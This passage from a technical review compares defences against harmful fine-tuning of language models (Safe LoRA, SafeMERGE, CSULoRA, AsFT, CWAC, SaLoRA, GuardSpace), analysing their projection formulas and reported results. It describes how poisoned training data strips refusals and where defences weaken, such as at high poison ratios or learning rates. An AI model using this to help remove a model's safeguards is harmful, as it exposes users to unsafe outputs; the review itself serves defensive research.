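Hsu and colleagues projected more matrices when more of the data was harmful: seven at 10%, 18 at 30%, 34 at 50%, and all 64 at 100%. A provider does not know what share of the data is harmful, so it could not set the number this way. Hsu and colleagues justify projecting all 64 matrices when every example was harmful by showing that the projected and original updates were much further apart than after training on mixed or harmless data. A provider might use that distance as a warning sign, but the paper gives no rule for using it to choose how many matrices to project.

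### Results on Llama-2

Hsu and colleagues used the 330 harmful instructions and GPT-4 grading from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, but reported the average grade, from 1 (safest) to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers without a refusal phrase. For the summaries, the task score is Rouge-1, a measure of word overlap. For the other datasets, it is the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

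| Fine-tuning data | Method | Task score | Harmfulness grade | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untouched model | 6.31 (MT-Bench), 34% (Rouge-1) | 1.058 | 3.03 |
| 100 harmful examples | Plain LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.76 |
| | SafeInstr | 5.74 | 1.064 | 1.21 |
| | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.055 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful examples | Plain LoRA | 50.66% | 2.63 | 45.45 |
| | SafeInstr | 50.21% | 1.32 | 10.30 |
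| | Safe LoRA | 49.79% | 1.297 | 8.79 |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 harmless examples | Plain LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.67 |
| | SafeInstr | 5.64 | 2.04 | 80.00 |
| | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.67 |

The Alpaca result is the most striking because it involves no attack. The 86.67% figure probably overstates the harm, because an average grade of 2.25 suggests that many answers without a refusal phrase were not very dangerous. Still, Safe LoRA brought both measures close to their original levels.

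SafeInstr was unlikely to do well in that test because it had so little safety data. Hsu and colleagues set the number of safety examples to 10% of the purely harmful dataset in every experiment, so this test had only ten among about 50,000 examples. Bianchi and colleagues had recommended about 3%, which would be 1,500. On the summaries, where there were ten safety examples and 100 harmful ones, SafeInstr came close to Safe LoRA.

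Safe LoRA also worked at higher poison ratios. When half the data was harmful, its attack success rate was 10.30%, compared with 80.91% for plain LoRA, and its Rouge-1 score was 49.71%, compared with 48.24%. But these figures seem to vary considerably between runs. Plain LoRA's attack success rate was 45.45% in the main experiment and 18.18% in this one, for what appears to be the same mixture with about 10% harmful data.

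### Weaker results on other models

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the matrices. On the mixed summaries, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 20.61% to 10.30%, while SafeInstr lowered it to 8.48%. With harmless summaries alone, Safe LoRA lowered attack success only from 7.27% to 6.97% and reduced Rouge-1 by 1.4 points. Hsu and colleagues report no Alpaca result for this model because training on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised attack success by only about three points.

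On a Gemma model, fine-tuning on the mixed summaries raised attack success to 93.33%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 32.42%, still far above the original 2.12%, and SafeInstr reduced it only to 90.61%. Safe LoRA also lowered Rouge-1 from 49.95% to 46.49%.

Other researchers' results vary even more, from no protection against openly harmful data in the GradShield experiments to a moderate improvement in Entesari and Fazlyab's. The two projection formulas help explain why the results depend so much on the model and the number of projected layers.

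### When the exact projection changes nothing

Hsu and colleagues do not work out what their formulas do to a typical alignment matrix, but basic linear algebra gives the answer. Suppose $V$ is square and has full rank, so that no column is a combination of the others. Then

$$\hat C = V\,V^{-1}(V^{\top})^{-1}V^{\top} = I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. A layer with 4,096 outputs has a 4,096-dimensional output space, and 4,096 independent columns span all of it. No part of the update lies outside that space, so there is nothing to remove. The similarity is exactly 1, and no threshold below 1 would select the layer.

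The same holds for any $V$ with full row rank. If $V$ has more columns than rows, the inverse in the formula does not exist, but replacing it with the pseudoinverse again gives the identity.

If the developer trained all the weights during alignment, the alignment matrix very probably has full rank, because the difference between two large trained matrices almost never has columns that are exact linear combinations of others. But if the developer used LoRA at rank 32, the alignment matrix would span at most 32 of the 4,096 output directions, and projecting onto them would remove most of a typical update.

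After training on the 100 harmful examples, however, the exact version had a harmfulness grade of 1.18, compared with 4.66 for plain LoRA, and an MT-Bench score of 5.96, compared with 4.54. The matrix Hsu and colleagues computed therefore cannot have been the identity matrix.

Rounding error is a plausible cause. The singular values of $V$ measure how strongly it acts in each direction, and $V^{\top}V$ squares them. If the largest is 10,000 times the smallest, squaring raises that ratio to 100 million, which is too large for single-precision arithmetic to resolve with roughly seven digits. The computed inverse would then be badly wrong in the weak directions. Software that discards those directions would also turn $\hat C$ into a real restriction. Hsu and colleagues report neither the rank of $V$ nor the numerical precision, so the cause is uncertain.

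The Safe LoRA paper adds to the confusion by describing $V$ as a single safety-related vector in the space of all weight matrices. Projecting an update onto one vector would leave only a multiple of $V$. The formula instead uses each column of $V$ as a separate direction, so it can keep the entire update.

### How the faster version shrinks an update

The faster version is not a true projection. A projection multiplies each direction by 1 or 0, keeping it or removing it. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $V$, the matrix $C$ multiplies the corresponding output directions by

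$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

Because the squared singular values add up to $\lVert V\rVert_F^2$, the average factor over a layer with $m$ outputs is

$$\frac1m\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lVert V\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert V\rVert_F}{m}.$$

For a square matrix, the average factor equals the root mean square of the entries of $V$. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, a 4,096 by 4,096 alignment matrix would have a norm of about 4.1, and the average factor would be 0.001. The factor would reach 1 only if alignment had changed a typical weight by 1, which is many times the size of an ordinary weight in these layers.

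For example, let $V$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 0.03 and 0.04, so its norm is 0.05. The exact projection leaves the update (1, 1) unchanged, but the faster version multiplies the update's entries by 0.0009/0.05 = 0.018 and 0.0016/0.05 = 0.032, shrinking the update to 2.6% of its original length.

The similarity test cannot detect this, because cosine similarity does not depend on length. In the example the similarity is 0.96, so the update would pass the test and keep its full length. An update that fails the test can lose nearly all of its length, so Safe LoRA may leave some updates unchanged and almost delete others.

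An update would avoid most of the shrinkage if it pointed along the strongest directions of $V$. If one direction holds 10% of the squared norm in the 4,096-dimensional case, its factor is 0.41. Most updates probably don't point along these directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) projected updates from both useful and harmful training onto the strongest directions of alignment matrices. The share of squared length that remained grew in proportion to the number of directions, and was the same when they used random directions.

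If an update is spread evenly in this way, its similarity score depends on the shape of $V$ and hardly at all on the customer's data. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a $V$ that acts equally in all directions gives a similarity of 1. If one direction holds 10% of the squared norm and the others share the rest equally, the similarity is 0.15, and the projection leaves less than 1% of the update's length.

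### How much of the safety comes from undoing the training

The experiment on purely harmful data fits this account closely. With every matrix projected, Llama-2's MT-Bench score, harmfulness grade and attack success rate were almost identical to the untouched model's. The average harmfulness grade differed by 0.003, which is about one grade point in total across 330 answers.

The results were similar for full fine-tuning. Training all the weights on the harmful examples raised the harmfulness grade to 4.71, and multiplying the whole weight change by $C$ reduced it to 1.05, with an MT-Bench score of 6.40. On Llama-3, harmful fine-tuning raised the MT-Bench score from 5.18 to 5.85, but Safe LoRA removed this gain along with the harm, lowering the score to 5.05.

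Deleting the customer's weight updates would produce almost the same scores. Losing all the training is a good outcome for a purely harmful upload, but a provider could achieve it by rejecting the job. MT-Bench doesn't measure the downside of losing the training, because it tests general ability that the model already had before fine-tuning.

The summaries are a better test because Llama-2 scored only 34% on them before training. Safe LoRA kept almost all of the improvement while removing most of the harm. The 57 matrices it left unchanged evidently held enough of what the model had learned about summarising. A few matrices seem able to cause much of the damage to safety while contributing little to the task. This would be useful to know even if the projection formula were wrong.

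Hsu and colleagues don't report two simple controls that would show what the alignment matrix contributes. Setting the same seven updates to zero would test whether $C\,\Delta W$ retains anything useful, and projecting seven randomly chosen updates would test whether the similarity score selects the right ones.

Ponkshe and colleagues did compare alignment directions with random ones to test the more general idea that alignment directions are safe. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful examples and then kept only the part of the update that lay in three quarters of the directions. The harmfulness grade was 3.66 with the strongest alignment directions and 3.55 or 3.56 with two kinds of random directions. It was 4.07 with the whole update and 2.80 before training. Keeping the alignment directions therefore gave no more protection than keeping random ones.

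The same directions also preserved more of what a model had learned from maths problems than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which weight changes have large effects, and that restricting updates to them "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature". They used true projections on five Llama and Qwen models and did not test Safe LoRA's faster formula. Their results undermine the reason Hsu and colleagues give for the method, but do not contradict the finding that changing a few selected matrices can help.

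### SafeMERGE: blending in a safe update

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's similarity test but change what happens to a layer that fails it. They first train a separate LoRA update, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, on harmful prompts with safe answers. They then replace each failing update with

$$\alpha\,\Delta W + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, one of the settings used in SafeMERGE, the layer keeps 80% of the customer's update and adds 20% of the safe one. If the two updates change a particular weight by 0.010 and −0.020, the blended change is 0.004. Safe LoRA's formula could have shrunk the customer's change to almost nothing. Unlike Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE needs data, but 500 or 1,000 safety examples produced the safest update for each model. The provider can train that update once and reuse it for every customer of the same model.

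Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks. Each cell below gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, followed by the harmful score on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, in per cent:

| Model | Before | Plain LoRA | SafeInstr | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 71.2 / 12.2 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
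| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 78.5 / 11.8 | 78.3 / 16.7 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 80.0 / 12.5 | 82.8 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 79.2 / 13.1 | 79.1 / 17.1 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE was safer than Safe LoRA on every model, and on three of them it was also safer than the model before fine-tuning. Removing the effect of the customer's fine-tuning could restore a model's original level of safety, but SafeMERGE's extra safety training can raise it above that level. SafeMERGE is therefore more useful for models with weak original alignment, such as Qwen-2.

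It merged 28 to 34 matrices at the thresholds Djuhera and colleagues preferred, although merging as few as eight reduced harm substantially. Raising the threshold increased safety and reduced task accuracy, and they found the same trade-off for Safe LoRA on GSM8K. In a further experiment with Llama-3.1, GSM8K accuracy was 42.1% when they chose layers by Euclidean distance and 78.5% when they used cosine similarity, so the choice of layers matters. But they did not compare the similarity test with a random choice of the same number of layers.

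All of this training data was harmless, so these results do not show that SafeMERGE would stop an attack. With poisoned data, a blend that keeps 80% of each failing update could retain much of the harm.

### CSULoRA: shrinking by degrees

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) needs no safety data and replaces the all-or-nothing choice with gradual shrinkage. It keeps only the strongest directions of $V$, enough to account for 95% of its squared norm. This avoids the full-rank problem, because some directions are left out unless $V$ is spread almost evenly over all of them.

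The method applies this restriction to both the layer's outputs and its inputs, which divides the update into four blocks. One block lies within the alignment directions on both sides, two lie within them on one side only, and the last lies outside on both sides. CSULoRA leaves the first block unchanged and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{in}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

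where $E_b$ is the block's squared norm, $E_{\text{in}}$ that of the first block and $E_{\text{total}}$ that of the whole update. These factors solve a small optimisation problem that balances staying close to the original update against a penalty on the other three blocks.

Suppose the squared norms are 10 for the first block, 20 for each of the two mixed blocks and 50 for the last. The reference value is 10 + 5 = 15. The mixed blocks keep 43% of their length and the last keeps 23%, so the whole update keeps about 45%. A block that held the entire update would keep 1/21 of its length, or 4.8%. Doubling $V$ or the update does not change these factors, but doubling $V$ in Safe LoRA's faster formula doubles the size of the projected update. A final step compresses the result back to the original LoRA rank.

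Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained on 19,000 harmless instruction examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Each cell gives the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, then the attack success rate, in per cent. SPLoRA deletes the LoRA updates it identifies as most likely to harm safety.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6 / 2.7 | 76.5 / 2.5 |
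| Plain LoRA | 83.0 / 60.6 | 84.4 / 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 / 62.1 | 85.1 / 4.0 |
| SPLoRA | 81.2 / 52.3 | 86.8 / 50.2 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 / 1.7 | 85.8 / 1.4 |

Safe LoRA failed on Llama but worked well on Gemma with the same threshold of 0.5. At 0.35, the value Hsu and colleagues used for Llama-2, Safe LoRA selected so few matrices that it made almost no difference. A provider would therefore have to tune the threshold for each model. SPLoRA's results also show that deleting a few updates is not enough if the damage lies elsewhere.

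CSULoRA changes every layer, so it does not depend on picking the right ones. It kept about 60% of the IFEval improvement on Llama and all of it on Gemma. The low attack success rates are promising, but they come from one training run per model and were scored by searching for refusal phrases, which does not measure how harmful an answer is.

Part of the benefit could again come from simply shrinking the update. If updates are spread as evenly as Ponkshe and colleagues found, the balance between the four blocks depends mainly on how many directions of $V$ CSULoRA keeps, and CSULoRA would shrink harmful and harmless updates by similar amounts. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the alignment directions may be entangled with ordinary learning, but they do not compare CSULoRA with multiplying each whole update by a single factor.

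## AsFT and CWAC, which penalise or restrict unsafe weight changes during training

Safe LoRA applies its projection after training, so the model can't train further to recover what it lost. AsFT and CWAC limit weight changes during training, so the model can keep learning the task within those limits. Both add a penalty to the loss, and CWAC also restricts the directions in which some weights can move.

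### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that small random changes to an aligned model's weights leave its refusals intact, but safety drops sharply once the changes exceed a certain size. Researchers call the region of safe changes a safety basin.

Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move the weights in each of two directions before the model became unsafe. The first, the alignment direction, is the difference between the aligned and base models' weights, which Safe LoRA also uses. The second, the harmful direction, is the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful examples.

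| Model | Safe distance, alignment direction | Safe distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

The AsFT paper calls this long, thin region a narrow safety basin. It reports that the harmful direction is almost orthogonal (at right angles) to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. From this it concludes that changes orthogonal to the alignment direction are the main source of lost safety.

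The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. It shows that one harmful direction is orthogonal to the alignment direction, but so are nearly all other directions in a space with millions of dimensions. These include most of the directions that the original safety basin research found to be safe over short distances. Harmless training probably moves the weights in nearly orthogonal directions too.

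The harmful direction is no more orthogonal to the alignment direction than chance would predict. Yang and colleagues argue that it is unusually orthogonal because random directions had a higher cosine, 0.0085. However, for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a truly random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so their random directions seem to share some structure with the alignment direction.

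### The penalty and its gradient

AsFT minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert C_\perp \Delta W\rVert^2, \qquad C_\perp = I - V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top},$$

where $\Delta W$ is a layer's weight update, $V$ is its alignment matrix, and the penalty applies to every layer that LoRA trains. $C_\perp$ removes the part of the update that lies along the columns of $V$, so only the rest adds to the loss.

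To find the gradient, write the squared norm as a trace. A projection is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so

$$\lVert C_\perp\Delta W\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W^{\top}C_\perp^{\top}C_\perp\Delta W) = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W^{\top}C_\perp\Delta W).$$

The gradient of the penalty with respect to $\Delta W$ is therefore $2\lambda\,C_\perp\Delta W$. For a LoRA update $\Delta W = sBA$, the chain rule gives

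$$\nabla_B = 2\lambda s\,C_\perp\Delta W A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A = 2\lambda s\,B^{\top}C_\perp\Delta W.$$

Suppose the alignment direction is (1, 0) and the update so far is (0.3, 0.4). The orthogonal part is (0, 0.4), so with $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 0.16 and its gradient is (0, 0.8). A gradient descent step on the penalty with a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the second entry to 0.32 and leaves the first unchanged. Like the KL loss in SafeGrad, the penalty has no effect at the first training step, because the update is still zero.

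The exact projection has the same problem here as in Safe LoRA. If $V$ has full rank, $C_\perp$ is zero and so is the penalty. In the preprint, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the projection onto the alignment directions with Safe LoRA's faster formula, $VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert_F$. The conference version omits this formula but reports the same main results.

The faster formula shrinks most updates to almost nothing, so the new $C_\perp$, which is the identity matrix minus that formula, keeps almost the whole update. If alignment changed a typical weight by 0.001, $C_\perp$ multiplies an average direction by 0.999. AsFT then penalises nearly every change, much like Lisa's distance penalty but always measured from the aligned model.

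This explanation fits equally well with an experiment that Yang and colleagues offer as support for their theory. When they penalised the part of the update along the alignment direction instead, the harmful score stayed high for every value of $\lambda$. With the faster formula, that penalty would be close to zero, so training would hardly differ from plain SFT.

Comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty of the same strength would show whether the alignment direction matters. For Safe LoRA-style projection, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that shrinking each update to the size of the projected update, without changing its direction, restored refusals as well as projection did.

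### Results for AsFT

Yang and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA updates on 1,000 examples for ten passes, with $\lambda = 1$. Each cell gives the harmful score and then task accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent:

| Poison ratio | AG News, plain SFT | AG News, AsFT | GSM8K, plain SFT | GSM8K, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 / 82.9 | 1.6 / 83.0 | 8.8 / 24.6 | 2.4 / 23.2 |
| 5% | 16.4 / 81.0 | 2.0 / 84.3 | 40.8 / 27.2 | 7.2 / 24.2 |
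| 10% | 17.6 / 84.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 / 84.3 | 6.8 / 84.5 | 34.0 / 22.4 | 15.8 / 23.2 |
| 20% | 46.8 / 83.8 | 6.0 / 82.8 | 60.0 / 24.6 | 20.8 / 24.8 |

AsFT reduced accuracy only slightly and removed most of the harm, but its protection on GSM8K weakened steadily as the share of harmful data rose. Individual scores are noisy. For example, under plain SFT, the harmful score on GSM8K fell from 56% to 34% when the share of harmful data rose from 10% to 15%.

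AsFT also reduced harmful outputs in other models. On AG News with 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 73.6% to 15.2% for Llama-3-8B, from 49.2% to 5.2% for Qwen-2-7B and from 32.0% to 6.0% for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy rose by two points on Llama-3 and fell by about two points on the others.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ needs little tuning in this setting. The harmful score fell as $\lambda$ rose from zero, and accuracy stayed stable until $\lambda$ exceeded 10. Yang and colleagues recommend any value between 0.1 and 10.

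For models without a published base version, AsFT proposes finding harmful directions by training on harmful data and steering the update away from them. Across datasets of 500 to 2,500 examples, this version's harmful score averaged 9.0%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary AsFT and 14.8% for plain SFT. Avoiding the known harmful directions therefore gave less protection than penalising nearly all directions, although a different set of harmful examples might have given better results.

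### CWAC's argument for two constraints

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting weight changes is not enough. They also want to limit changes in activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model processes text. For a layer with weights $W$, input activations $h$ and output $f(Wh)$, they approximate the change in the output as

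$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0)\odot(W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0),$$

where the subscript 0 marks values in the aligned model and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term comes from changed activations and the second from changed weights. If $f$ leaves its input unchanged, $W_0 = 2$, $h_0 = 1$, $\Delta h = 0.2$ and $\Delta W = 0.1$, the terms are 0.4 and 0.1. The exact change is 0.52, because the approximation omits $\Delta W\,\Delta h = 0.02$.

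They argue that holding only the weights in place leaves the first term free. Holding only the activations in place covers only a sample of prompts, and the changed weights can still alter the response to other prompts.

The second half of the argument is sound, but the first half relies on activations changing independently of the weights. For a given prompt, a layer's input changes only if weights in earlier layers change. A limit on weights is therefore insufficient only when it leaves some layers or directions free, as the weight restriction in CWAC does.

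### A safety subspace and a penalty on features

In each layer it protects, CWAC restricts only the output matrix of the feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Before training, Peng and colleagues run harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect this matrix's inputs as the columns of $X$. An update that satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$ leaves the matrix's output on all these inputs unchanged.

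To find such updates, they compute the eigenvectors of $XX^{\top}$. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is a direction that the harmful prompts hardly use. They place these eigenvectors in a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection

$$\Pi = \hat U\hat U^{\top}.$$

At each training step, CWAC multiplies the matrix's gradient on the right by $\Pi$. Suppose every measured harmful prompt produces the input (1, 0), and one row of the gradient is (3, 4). The projection changes it to (0, 4), so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the corresponding row of weights by (0, −0.4). The output for (1, 0) stays the same, but the output for a new harmful prompt with the input (0.8, 0.6) would change by −0.24.

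The second part of CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request. The encoder and decoder compute

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(r-b)), \qquad \hat r = W_{\text{dec}}z+b,$$

where $r$ is the activation vector, $b$ is a learned offset, and TopK sets all but the $K$ largest features to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat r$ as close to $r$ as possible. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million tokens, of which 70% came from harmful prompts that the model refused and the rest from ordinary web text.

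They select 100 features that they consider critical for safety and record their values on harmful prompts before fine-tuning. The training loss is then

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert z_b-z_b^{\text{aligned}}\rVert^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of harmful prompts in the batch and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty lets other features change freely, which should leave more room for learning than a penalty on whole activation vectors. It depends on choosing the right features, since a feature that responds to harmful prompts may represent their topic and have nothing to do with refusal.

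Training the autoencoder took 6.5 hours, and computing the projections for Llama-2-7B took 18 minutes. A provider does both once per model. Fine-tuning took 44 to 46 minutes per pass, compared with 42 for plain SFT.

### Results and ablations for CWAC

The main experiments used full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Each cell gives the harmful score and then task accuracy, averaged over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K, in per cent:

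| Model | Plain SFT | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 18.9 / 78.1 | 10.8 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 17.6 / 73.8 | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 33.7 / 74.3 | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 29.5 / 86.4 | 10.1 / 91.6 |

CWAC was the safest method on all four models and matched plain SFT's task performance. AsFT was much less accurate than plain SFT on GSM8K, where Llama-3 scored 40.4% with AsFT and 75.9% with plain SFT. AsFT's penalty weight may need different tuning when all the model's parameters are trainable.

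The accuracy figures warrant some caution. For Llama-2 on GSM8K after plain SFT, Peng and colleagues report 70.8%, Yang and colleagues about 24%, and Qi and colleagues about 42%. Different amounts of training may explain part of this gap, but it is very large for the same model and task.

When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on poisoned SST-2 data, its harmful score rose from 10.5% at a poison ratio of 5% to 30.8% at 50% with CWAC, and from 38.5% to 45.8% with AsFT. Both methods did worse at high learning rates, with harmful scores of about 82% for AsFT and 68% for CWAC at a rate of 0.0001. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that AsFT tolerates a wide range of learning rates, though they compared it only with methods that add safety data.

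Peng and colleagues also tested each part of CWAC alone. The averages below, in per cent, follow from their harmful scores on the three tasks:

| Model | Weight restriction only | Activation penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The CWAC paper concludes that both parts are necessary, but the evidence is mixed. On Mistral, the weight restriction alone was safer than full CWAC, though its accuracy was four points lower. On Llama-2, the paper gives an average of 17.8% for the weight restriction, which does not match the task scores it reports. The correct average reduces the benefit of combining the parts to less than two points. That is smaller than the variation between experiments, since full CWAC scored 9.9% on SST-2 in the main results and 15.8%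 in this test. The evidence for combining the parts is stronger on Llama-3 and Gemma.

### SaLoRA and GuardSpace

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) restricts what a LoRA update can add to a layer's output. Before training, the method runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the aligned model and finds the 32 strongest directions in each layer's outputs. A fixed matrix placed after the LoRA update then removes these directions from it, so the update cannot change the output along them for any prompt. The update can still change a harmful prompt's output in the thousands of other directions. After training on the harmless Alpaca data at rank 32, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of harmful prompts with SaLoRA and 31.7% with plain LoRA. The fixed matrix makes learning harder, and SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on reasoning tasks unless training started from specially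 chosen values of $A$ and $B$. Its protection may not extend to poisoned data, where Entesari and Fazlyab found almost no benefit.

GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), restricts which inputs an update can respond to. Like CWAC, it collects a layer's inputs on harmful prompts and computes a projection $P$ onto their null space, the directions in which those inputs have no component. The layer then computes $(W' + BAP)x$, where $W'$ is the frozen part of its weights. For any measured input, $Px$ is zero, so training $A$ and $B$ cannot change the layer's output. If every trained layer is restricted this way, the first passes on the same activations as before, and so does each later one. The model's response to a measured prompt is therefore fixed, at least up to the first token of the answer.

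The guarantee is probably approximate in practice. As the paper describes it, the method keeps only directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero. But 520 prompts of a dozen tokens each would supply more than 6,000 input vectors, enough to span all 4,096 dimensions in a typical Llama-2 layer. That would leave no directions for learning, so the code presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero.

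The projection provides most of GuardSpace's protection. Llama-2 fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data had a harmful score of 3.6% with the full method and 52.0% without the projection. GuardSpace also initialises $A$ and $B$ from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, and without this initialisation the score was 5.2%.

### How a penalty differs from a restriction

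A strong task gradient can outweigh a penalty. With an exact projection, plain gradient descent and a constant task gradient, AsFT's orthogonal update settles where the two forces balance:

$$C_\perp\Delta W = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,C_\perp\,g_{\text{task}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty balances an orthogonal task gradient of length 0.2 when the change reaches length 0.1. Doubling the gradient doubles the change, so more harmful examples can push the model further. A restriction keeps a direction blocked however strong the gradient is. The results on GSM8K fit this difference. As the poison ratio rose from 0 to 20%, AsFT's harmful score climbed from 2.4% to 20.8%, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%.

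CWAC projects only the gradient, so AdamW's rescaling can still move the weight matrix slightly outside the permitted subspace. SaLoRA and GuardSpace build their restrictions into the layer, so they hold with any optimiser.

A restriction protects only the directions that the provider has measured, and the task gradient can move the weights freely in all others. GuardSpace's harmful score was 24.8% with 120 harmful prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. AsFT's broad penalty needs no harmful prompts and also weakly limits changes in directions that nobody has measured. Adding prompts to a null-space restriction protects more directions but leaves fewer for learning the task, although in GuardSpace's tests accuracy on GSM8K remained stable as the number of prompts grew.

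## What the defences cost in task accuracy

A defence can keep a model safe by preventing it from learning, so a harmful score means little without the model's task accuracy. Most papers that introduce a defence report only a small loss of accuracy. In their September 2026 benchmark, Entesari and Fazlyab found much larger losses on arithmetic, and some of the safest models had learned nothing.

### A benchmark with half the data harmful

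They tested eight defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B: their own chance constraint, SafeGrad, Lisa, AsFT, SaLoRA, Safe LoRA, Booster and Vaccine. They first trained each released model on 5,000 safe answers from BeaverTails to align it. Booster and Vaccine replace this stage with their own safety training. They then fine-tuned the aligned model for 20 passes over 500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, using three random seeds.

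GSM8K shows the cost most clearly. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B, in per cent, were:

| Model | Harmful score | Accuracy | Share of accuracy gain | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 43.0 | 28.0 | | |
| Aligned model | 35.0 | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain SFT | 63.7 | 63.3 | 100 | 100 |
| SaLoRA | 65.6 | 65.5 | 105 | 107 |
| SafeGrad | 49.5 | 54.2 | 80 | 51 |
| Lisa | 53.2 | 29.0 | 26 | 63 |
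| Chance constraint | 36.0 | 26.7 | 21 | 3 |
| AsFT | 34.8 | 13.8 | −7 | −1 |
| Safe LoRA | 35.8 | 13.5 | −8 | 3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. They place each defence on a scale where the aligned model is 0 and plain SFT is 100. SafeGrad, for example, gained 37.2 of the 46.3 points that plain SFT gained, or 80%.

A defence's results need to be compared with both plain SFT and the aligned model. AsFT left the model slightly worse at arithmetic than it was before fine-tuning, so the provider could have had the same safety by returning the aligned model untouched. A comparison with plain SFT alone would miss this, because it shows only that AsFT was 50 points less accurate and 29 points safer. Peng and colleagues also found a large loss on GSM8K with AsFT when they tested CWAC, although Yang and colleagues report that AsFT maintains accuracy.

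Entesari and Fazlyab argue for choosing the most accurate method that keeps harm at the aligned model's level. By this rule, their own method is the best choice on all three models. But the choice depends heavily on how strict the limit on harm is. With 5% harmful data, SafeGrad had a harmful score of 41.5% and an accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 38.6% and 39.5% for the chance constraint. A provider that could accept about three more points of harm would gain about 23 points of accuracy by choosing SafeGrad.

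Accuracy under the chance constraint also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Elsewhere in the paper, a single result for the same method, model and task gives a harmful score of 30.3% and an accuracy of 14.0%. If this was one of the three runs, the other two had an average harmful score of about 39% and an average accuracy of about 33%, which fits the reported standard deviations closely. The model probably learned nothing in one run, and in the others it learned a moderate amount while its harmful score rose by about four points.

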